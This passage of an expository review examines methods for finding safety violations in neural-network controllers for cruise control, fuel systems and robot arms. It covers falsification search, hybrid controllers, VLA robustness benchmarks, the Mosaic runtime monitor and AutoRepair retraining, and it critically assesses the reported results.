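So the results support the narrower conclusion that one search algorithm is not enough to test either kind of controller. Each of the four algorithms missed at least one controller in which another found a failure. No algorithm found a failure in 12 of the neural networks, in a total of 1,440 trials and up to 432,000 simulations. Some of these networks may be safe, but more searches of the same kind can't establish that. Ma and other colleagues later built FalsifAI, a search tool that also uses information from inside the network.

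### Combining the two kinds of controller

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating a critical part. Citing this practice in the road-vehicle standards, Song and colleagues built hybrid controllers for four of their systems, each from one network and one traditional controller. They tried three designs:

- **Random switching** picks one of the two controllers by chance, either every 0.1 seconds or every second.
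- **Averaging** takes the mean of the two commands. If one controller asks a car to brake at 4 m/s² and the other to accelerate at 1 m/s², the car brakes at 1.5 m/s².
- **Scenario-dependent switching** follows a rule written by an engineer. For example, the controller that recovers better takes over when the error is large, and the more precise one takes over once the system has settled.

The next table adds up the successful trials of all four search algorithms, so the maximum is 120. Where an entry is a range, it covers the results for that system's different networks.

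| System | Traditional alone | AI alone | Scenario-dependent | Averaging | Random, 0.1 s | Random, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | 2–41 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Fuel control | 20 | 0–40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Water tank | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

The researchers recommend scenario-dependent switching and write that it outperformed the other designs in most cases. Their judgement covers all the requirements, and this design did have a good average error in cruise control. But their counts of hard safety violations don't support the preference. In cruise control, scenario-dependent switching had the most violations of any hybrid. On the reactor, all four algorithms made it violate the safety requirement, succeeding 3, 1, 10 and 11 times, although none had done so with any of the three networks alone.

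The weakness may have come from the reactor's traditional controller, which failed in nearly every trial, or from the moment of switching. Song and colleagues did not trace it. Averaging did better, with a single violation. (Their text describes the averaging hybrid as unbroken, but their table includes that one.)

With random switching every 0.1 seconds, the algorithms found violations in only two trials, both in cruise control. With switching every second, they found violations in 154, which the researchers attributed to inconsistent control. Switching every 0.1 seconds is probably too fast for the plant to follow either controller, so the hybrid behaves much like an average of the two. A hybrid can be less safe than one of its parts, so a certifier would need to see it tested as a separate controller.

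### Robot arms in a physics simulator

Simulink models need equations that describe each system accurately, and these are hard to write for a robot arm that pushes and grips objects. Zhou, Song and colleagues, including Ma, therefore used Nvidia's physics simulator to build a benchmark of eight manipulation tasks in *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2023). The paper appeared at a software engineering conference in 2024. The controllers are again neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning.

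According to the project's page *falsification framework*, the program here looks for a bad initial configuration, such as an awkward starting position, whereas for cruise control it looks for a bad input signal over time.

The researchers compared random search, Nelder-Mead and dual annealing, again with 30 trials of up to 300 simulations for each controller. Dual annealing did best overall, though random search beat it by one success on each of two tasks. Nelder-Mead did poorly, perhaps because it got stuck in local minima. A global version of Nelder-Mead had been one of the stronger algorithms in the Simulink benchmark, so testers can't assume that an algorithm that works well on one kind of system will work well on another.

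Networks that had earned high rewards in training could still fail their task. The benchmark has no traditional controllers for comparison, so it can't show whether learning made the arms less safe. Traditional robot controllers often come with performance guarantees, but they usually handle one task and need precise information about the object.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model needs less specific preparation. It takes a written instruction and a camera image, and outputs a small movement of the robot's gripper. It then gets a new image and chooses the next movement, repeating this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. In *VLATest* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues, including Ma, tested seven VLA models in the simulator ManiSkill2. The models were three versions of Google's RT-1, RT-1-X, two sizes of Octo, and OpenVLA.

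VLATest generates random scenes by varying ten properties: the type, position and orientation of the objects to handle; the type, position, orientation and number of other objects on the table; the brightness; and the camera's position and angle. It discards impossible tasks, such as putting an apple into a drinks can. The study used 18,604 scenes and 78,604 simulation runs. Because the scenes are generated at random rather than by a guided search, the results also estimate how often a model succeeds on scenes of this kind.

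Success was rare. The table shows results for 1,000 scenes per task, with up to three extra objects and normal light and camera settings.

| Task | Average of seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 12.8% | 34.4% (RT-1, longest training) |
| Move one object near another | 6.0% | 12.7% (OpenVLA) |
| Put one object on another | 1.2% | 2.3% (RT-1-X) |
| Put one object into another | 0.5% | 1.1% (OpenVLA and both Octo models) |

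(The paper's text gives 12.4% for the first average, but the seven results average 12.8%.)

The best RT-1 version had scored 92% in its developers' own evaluation, on a different set of tasks. Many failures happened early, and in the pick-up task the models grasped the right object in only 23.3% of scenes. Splitting the instruction for the hardest task into two steps helped the models move the object correctly in 6.2% of scenes, up from 0.6%, but didn't increase the number of completed tasks.

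Wang and colleagues then took the 1,434 successful runs and repeated each three times under changed conditions. With the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, the models succeeded in 61.3% of the repeats. With the camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5°, they succeeded in only 34.0%. Small alignment errors had similarly reduced the performance of the driving perception systems that Gao and colleagues tested.

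The researchers did not repeat the runs under unchanged conditions, so chance could explain part of these losses. It probably doesn't explain much, because in the task of moving one object near another, three models succeeded again in every repeat under new lighting.

The average success rate for picking up objects fell from 12.8% to 3.3% when the objects were unfamiliar. Rewording the instruction lowered the average by about a third, though OpenVLA, which contains a large language model, did slightly better with the new wording (6.4%, up from 5.9%).

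The researchers argue that they used enough scenes because 1,000 of them covered every target position on the table. This measure of coverage is weak because it ignores combinations of position, lighting and neighbouring objects. The researchers acknowledge its limits and note that no established measure exists for these models.

### Newer models in 2026

The models in VLATest date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones are far more capable on standard tasks. *LIBERO-MOR*, a benchmark from November 2026, shows that they still lose much of that ability when conditions change. A version of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 95.0% of normal runs and 57.4% of disturbed ones. Changes to the environment reduced success the least, to 72.1%, while disturbing the robot's sense of its own position reduced it the most, to 53.5%. Another recent model, pi0.5, succeeded in 56.2% of runs with disturbed images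 and 66.7% with disturbed instructions. The tasks and disturbances differ from those in VLATest, so the figures don't measure progress between the two studies.

Changes in wording also remain a problem. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrased instructions reduced the success rate of a two-armed version of pi0.5 by 63.6% relative to its normal rate, and random English words reduced it by 91.2%. The success rate of another model, ACT, hardly changed in either case. The researchers suspect that ACT does not use the instructions at all, in which case its stable score is not evidence that it can interpret them.

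VLATest's random scenes also took more than 580 hours of GPU time, and its developers suggested guided search as a way to find failures with less computation. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which cites their work, proposes generating tests aimed at finding failures in the same kind of model.

*Colosseum V2* also compared simulation with real robots on five tasks. The simulation broadly matched the real robots on which disturbances did more harm, but it did not accurately predict the robots' success rates.

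## Experiments on finding and repairing unsafe control

The search algorithms in Song and colleagues' benchmark treated every network as a black box, and each missed violations that another found. Ma and his colleagues have tried two ways of giving the search more information. FalsifAI tracks the network's neurons during a run, and Mosaic builds a small statistical model of the whole system. A third tool, AutoRepair, starts with runs known to be unsafe and retrains the network to avoid them.

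### Following neurons over time

*FalsifAI* (2023) points out that the robustness value depends only on the system's output. Two simulated drives can therefore both have a robustness value of 3 metres even if the network behaved in the first as it had in a hundred earlier drives, while in the second several neurons became active for the first time. The second drive may be the better place to search next, but the robustness value does not show this.

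Testers of image classifiers often count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one image. A controller network runs hundreds of times in a single drive, so FalsifAI's developers added time to the definition. A poster by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, also titled *FalsifAI*, sorts their eight criteria into three groups:

- **Instant (two criteria):** at some moment the neuron exceeds a threshold, or is among the *k* most active.
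- **Interval (two):** one of those conditions holds without a break for a set time.
- **Differential (four):** within an interval the neuron's activation rises by more than a threshold, falls by more than a threshold, rises continuously or falls continuously.

As an invented example, the threshold could be 0.5 and the interval two seconds. The first differential criterion would then count a neuron as covered if it goes from 0.1 to 0.7 in 1.5 seconds because the lead car brakes hard, but not if the same rise takes 20 seconds because the lead car slows gently.

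FalsifAI works in two loops. The outer loop generates inputs and prioritizes those that increase coverage. The inner loop starts from one of these and runs an ordinary falsification search. If it finds nothing, the outer loop supplies a different starting point, so the search doesn't use its whole budget refining one unpromising input.

FalsifAI's developers tested 18 networks on three systems: cruise control, fuel control and a power converter. They compared FalsifAI with two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, and with a baseline that tries to cover the space of possible inputs and ignores the neurons. Lyu's *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* charts the successes in 30 trials on six cruise-control networks. FalsifAI clearly beat Breach and S-TaLiRo, but its results were only "close to or better than" those of the input-coverage baseline.

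Much of FalsifAI's advantage over the older tools therefore probably comes from spreading out the search, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage guides the search better than input coverage does, but they also note that FalsifAI doesn't always perform best. Coverage is only a guide to where to search, and a network can still fail on an untried sequence of inputs even when every neuron has been covered.

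### A statistical map of the system

Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, which Ma co-wrote, replace the system with a much simpler model that a computer can analyse exactly. (A journal version followed in 2026; the figures below are from 2023.) They build the model from recorded runs:

1. Simulate the system on 20,000 random inputs, recording its states, the controller's commands and the robustness values.
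2. Compress each state to three numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Divide each number's range into ten intervals, which gives a grid of up to 1,000 cells.
3. Round the commands to whole numbers.
4. Label a cell unsafe if any recorded state in it violated the requirement, and safe otherwise.
5. Count the moves between cells. If the system was in cell A with command −2 on 200 occasions, and moved to cell B on 150 of them, the probability of that move is 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)
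6. Where a cell mixes safe and unsafe states, train a classifier to separate them, then rebuild the model.

The result is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. The finished models had between 323 and 1,507 states. A program called PRISM then checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state from a given state within ten steps is above 80%.

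Mosaic's first use is as a monitor that runs this check every five seconds of simulated time. If the answer is yes, a traditional controller takes over from the network. The table gives the average share of time steps, over 100 random runs, in which the system met its safety requirement and a separate performance target. The supervised networks learned from examples, and the others were trained by reinforcement learning.

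| System and network | Safety: network alone | Safety: with Mosaic | Performance: network alone | Performance: with Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 98.8% | 98.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% |
| Cruise control, SAC | 93.0% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 85.4% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Cruise control, supervised 1 | 51.1% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 63.6% |
| Cruise control, supervised 2 | 53.1% | 97.3% | 81.6% | 69.2% |
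| Fuel control, supervised 1 | 84.5% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 66.6% |
| Fuel control, supervised 2 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 60.4% |
| Chemical reactor, DDPG | 83.6% | 100% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Chemical reactor, TD3 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

Safety improved for five networks, stayed the same for two and fell for two. The traditional cruise controller alone scored 97.4% for safety and 64.8% for performance, almost the same as the first supervised network with Mosaic. The traditional controller was therefore probably in charge most of the time, which makes the largest gains less impressive. This kind of monitor also needs a good fallback controller. In fuel control, the traditional controller scored 71.8% for safety, worse than either network, so switching to it made the system less safe.

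Even 97.5% is a poor result for a hard safety requirement, since the car was too close for more than a second of an average 50-second drive. The five-second gap between checks is also long, because a car at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time.

### Using the map to search

Mosaic can also guide falsification. For each candidate input, it applies the same PRISM check to the system's state five seconds into the run. It queues the candidates that seem likely to lead to an unsafe state and starts a local search from each in turn. Xie and colleagues report that Mosaic did best or tied for best on 13 of 16 combinations of network and requirement, with 30 trials of each method.

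They also tested a variant of Mosaic that fills the queue at random instead of using the model, which makes it possible to see what the model contributes. Some of the printed figures look like copying errors. Three of Mosaic's results on the second cruise-control requirement have exactly the same average times and simulation counts as three of the variant's results on the first. Six other combinations, involving the supervised networks for cruise and fuel control, don't have this problem. Adding up their 180 trials per method gives:

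| Method | Successful trials out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | 94 |
| Mosaic with a random queue | 85 |
| Breach | 38 |
| Random search | 21 |

Mosaic keeps most of its improvement over Breach when the model is removed. As with FalsifAI, repeatedly restarting the search from new places seems to matter more than the information used to choose them. Mosaic can be slow. On the TD3 cruise controller, its successful trials averaged 281 seconds, compared with 39 for Breach, though Mosaic succeeded in 22 trials and Breach in 18.

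### What a guarantee about the model is worth

PRISM's calculation is exact for the model, but it doesn't prove how the car will behave. Formal verification covers every output the real network can produce, whereas Mosaic's model contains only what happened in the recorded runs. If the lead car never drove in stop-and-go traffic in those 20,000 simulations, any move between cells that occurs only in such traffic has a probability of zero in the model. The grid also loses detail, because two states in the same cell may differ in a way that determines whether the car stops in time.

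Xie and colleagues checked each model's labels on 1,000 random runs. The labels were right for 99.9% of states in fuel control and the reactor, but only 86% in cruise control. This test doesn't cover the probabilities of moving between states, which every PRISM answer depends on. The 80% threshold is also generous, since a state with a 70% chance of a violation in the next ten steps passes the check.

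Mosaic can analyze systems that verification can't, but it doesn't provide verification's guarantee. It is a reasonable way to decide when to switch controllers or where to search, but its "safe" verdicts shouldn't be used as proofs in a safety case.

### Tools from other groups

Researchers outside Ma's group have taken a different approach to the cost of searching. In one self-driving example, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, found that running the neural network took up 79% of the search time. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network during the search with a much simpler program. For the self-driving example, the program is a single line that computes the steering command from the car's angle to the road, η, and its distance from the centre line, *d*:

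steering = 0.207 η − 0.313 *d* − 0.272

When Synthify finds a violation with this stand-in, it repeats the run with the real network. If the violation disappears, Synthify adjusts the stand-in to behave more like the network and continues searching.

Synthify also divides a requirement into its parts. The self-driving car had to satisfy four limits, two on its angle and two on its distance from the centre. In 50 trials, an established tool, PSY-TaLiRo, found violations of only the two angle limits. Synthify usually works on the limit that has come closest to being violated, but sometimes picks one at random so that it also tests those that are harder to violate.

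On eight systems, Synthify's success rate was on average 83.5% higher than PSY-TaLiRo's. It found a single violation 12.8 times faster, and its violations covered 137.7% more of the separate limits. Synthify is faster because it does not run the network, so its speed advantage should be smallest when the network is small or the plant is slow to simulate.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, offers a broader comparison. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight entrants in the falsification category. Each tool got ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. FalsifAI and Mosaic did not take part, so the competition doesn't show how they compare with the newest tools.

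Ma co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced one of the entrants, ForeSee, which handles requirements that combine quantities on different scales. In an example with invented margins, an engine is 200 revolutions per minute below a limit of 4,750, and the car is 15 units below a speed limit of 120. The engine is proportionally much closer to its limit, but the robustness value is the smaller margin, 15, so an ordinary search would concentrate on speed. ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers by choosing one part of the requirement at a time.

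The organisers declined to name a winner, understandably, since no method did best on every requirement. One requirement is that a car with automatic transmission stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. With a restricted form of input, random search did not violate it in any of ten trials. GLLMPro, a new tool that has a large language model propose the inputs, violated it on the first simulation in every trial. The prompts included the names of the signals, which may have helped the model guess that full throttle without braking would make the car go fast. On another transmission requirement, random search succeeded in all ten trials and GLLMPro in nine.

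Two of the competition's systems have neural network controllers. No tool that reported results for one of them, a steam condenser, found a violation. One algorithm, Part-X, estimates upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs that cause a violation, which would be most useful to a certifier in cases like this, where none has been found. For the condenser with restricted inputs, its upper bound was 0.0027%, at 95% confidence.

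But that number is not always reliable. On one transmission requirement, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in all ten trials. Random search found a violation of the same requirement after an average of 74 simulations, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the bounds in depth, but they reran most of the inputs that the tools submitted as violations and found that some were not violations under the standard definition.

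### How AutoRepair corrects a network

A violation tells an engineer that the controller did something wrong, but not what it should have done. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, which Ma also co-wrote, search for that missing answer and use it as training data. Take a car that starts braking too late:

1. AutoRepair simulates the system on 10,000 random inputs and picks out the runs that violate the safety requirement.
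2. In each of these, it finds when the violation began and ended, for example from 23 to 26 seconds.
3. It looks for a "patch", a short replacement for part of the network's command signal. The patch has to start by 23 seconds, since a command can't change what has already happened, and end by 26. Six numbers describe it: its start, its end and four points that fix its shape.
4. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates, tries to raise the robustness value while changing the original commands as little as possible. These aims conflict, so it returns a range of compromises.
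5. AutoRepair chooses one, such as braking two seconds earlier, and reruns the simulation. The network controls the car before and after the patch. If another violation appears, AutoRepair repairs that as well.
6. The states and commands from the repaired run go into the training data, and the network is trained again.

The method assumes that the controller caused the violation. In a complete driving system, someone would first have to establish this, as MoDitector does by tracing collisions to modules.

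Lyu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a compromise in step 5: the patch that only just satisfies the requirement, the one closest to the original commands, and a random one that satisfies it. They tested two networks for each of three systems. The table shows the share of safe runs in a set of 1,000 random runs not used in the retraining.

| Network | Before repair | Just safe enough | Closest to original | Random choice |
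|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

With the best option for each network, safety improved in all six cases, by 0.4 to 14.2 percentage points. The two smallest gains were only four or five runs in 1,000. Results on the new runs were within 1.5 points of those on the retraining inputs, so the networks had learned more than the particular runs that AutoRepair corrected. An engineer could have picked the best option without the test set, because it also ranked first on the retraining inputs for every network.

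However, the new inputs were random inputs of the same kind. Lyu and colleagues don't report running a guided search against the repaired networks, although the earlier benchmark had shown that such a search often breaks controllers that do well on random inputs. The best repaired version of the second cruise controller still failed in 33 of 1,000 drives.

### When a repair breaks something else

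Six of the 18 repairs made the system less safe. The first cruise controller got worse by the most. It had 974 safe runs and 26 failures before the repair, but only 760 safe runs afterwards on the same inputs, so at least 214 safe runs became unsafe. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to brake earlier in one situation can change what it does in many others.

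The same problem can occur even when the score improves. The best repair of the second cruise controller cut the number of unsafe runs from 159 to 33, but the published totals don't show how many of those 33 were old failures that the repair missed and how many were new. This matters to anyone who relied on the earlier tests, because a run that the old network passed is no longer evidence about the new one. Rerunning the old tests takes little computing time compared with the repair itself, which took about 280 hours for this network's 1,800 unsafe training runs.

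When a repair goes wrong, Lyu and colleagues suggest adjusting the training settings or choosing the patch differently. This can work if the test set is large enough to reveal the damage. With 1,000 random runs, a fall of 21 points is obvious, but a new failure that occurs once in 10,000 drives would probably go unnoticed.

The researchers also checked whether the repairs harmed other aspects of performance, and found little damage overall. The second cruise controller covered almost the same distance and held its set speed almost as well. One fuel controller became safer but held the ratio of air to fuel less accurately. A water-tank controller became steadier, but a successful safety repair will tend to improve steadiness because they define it as the share of time in which the system meets a safety requirement.
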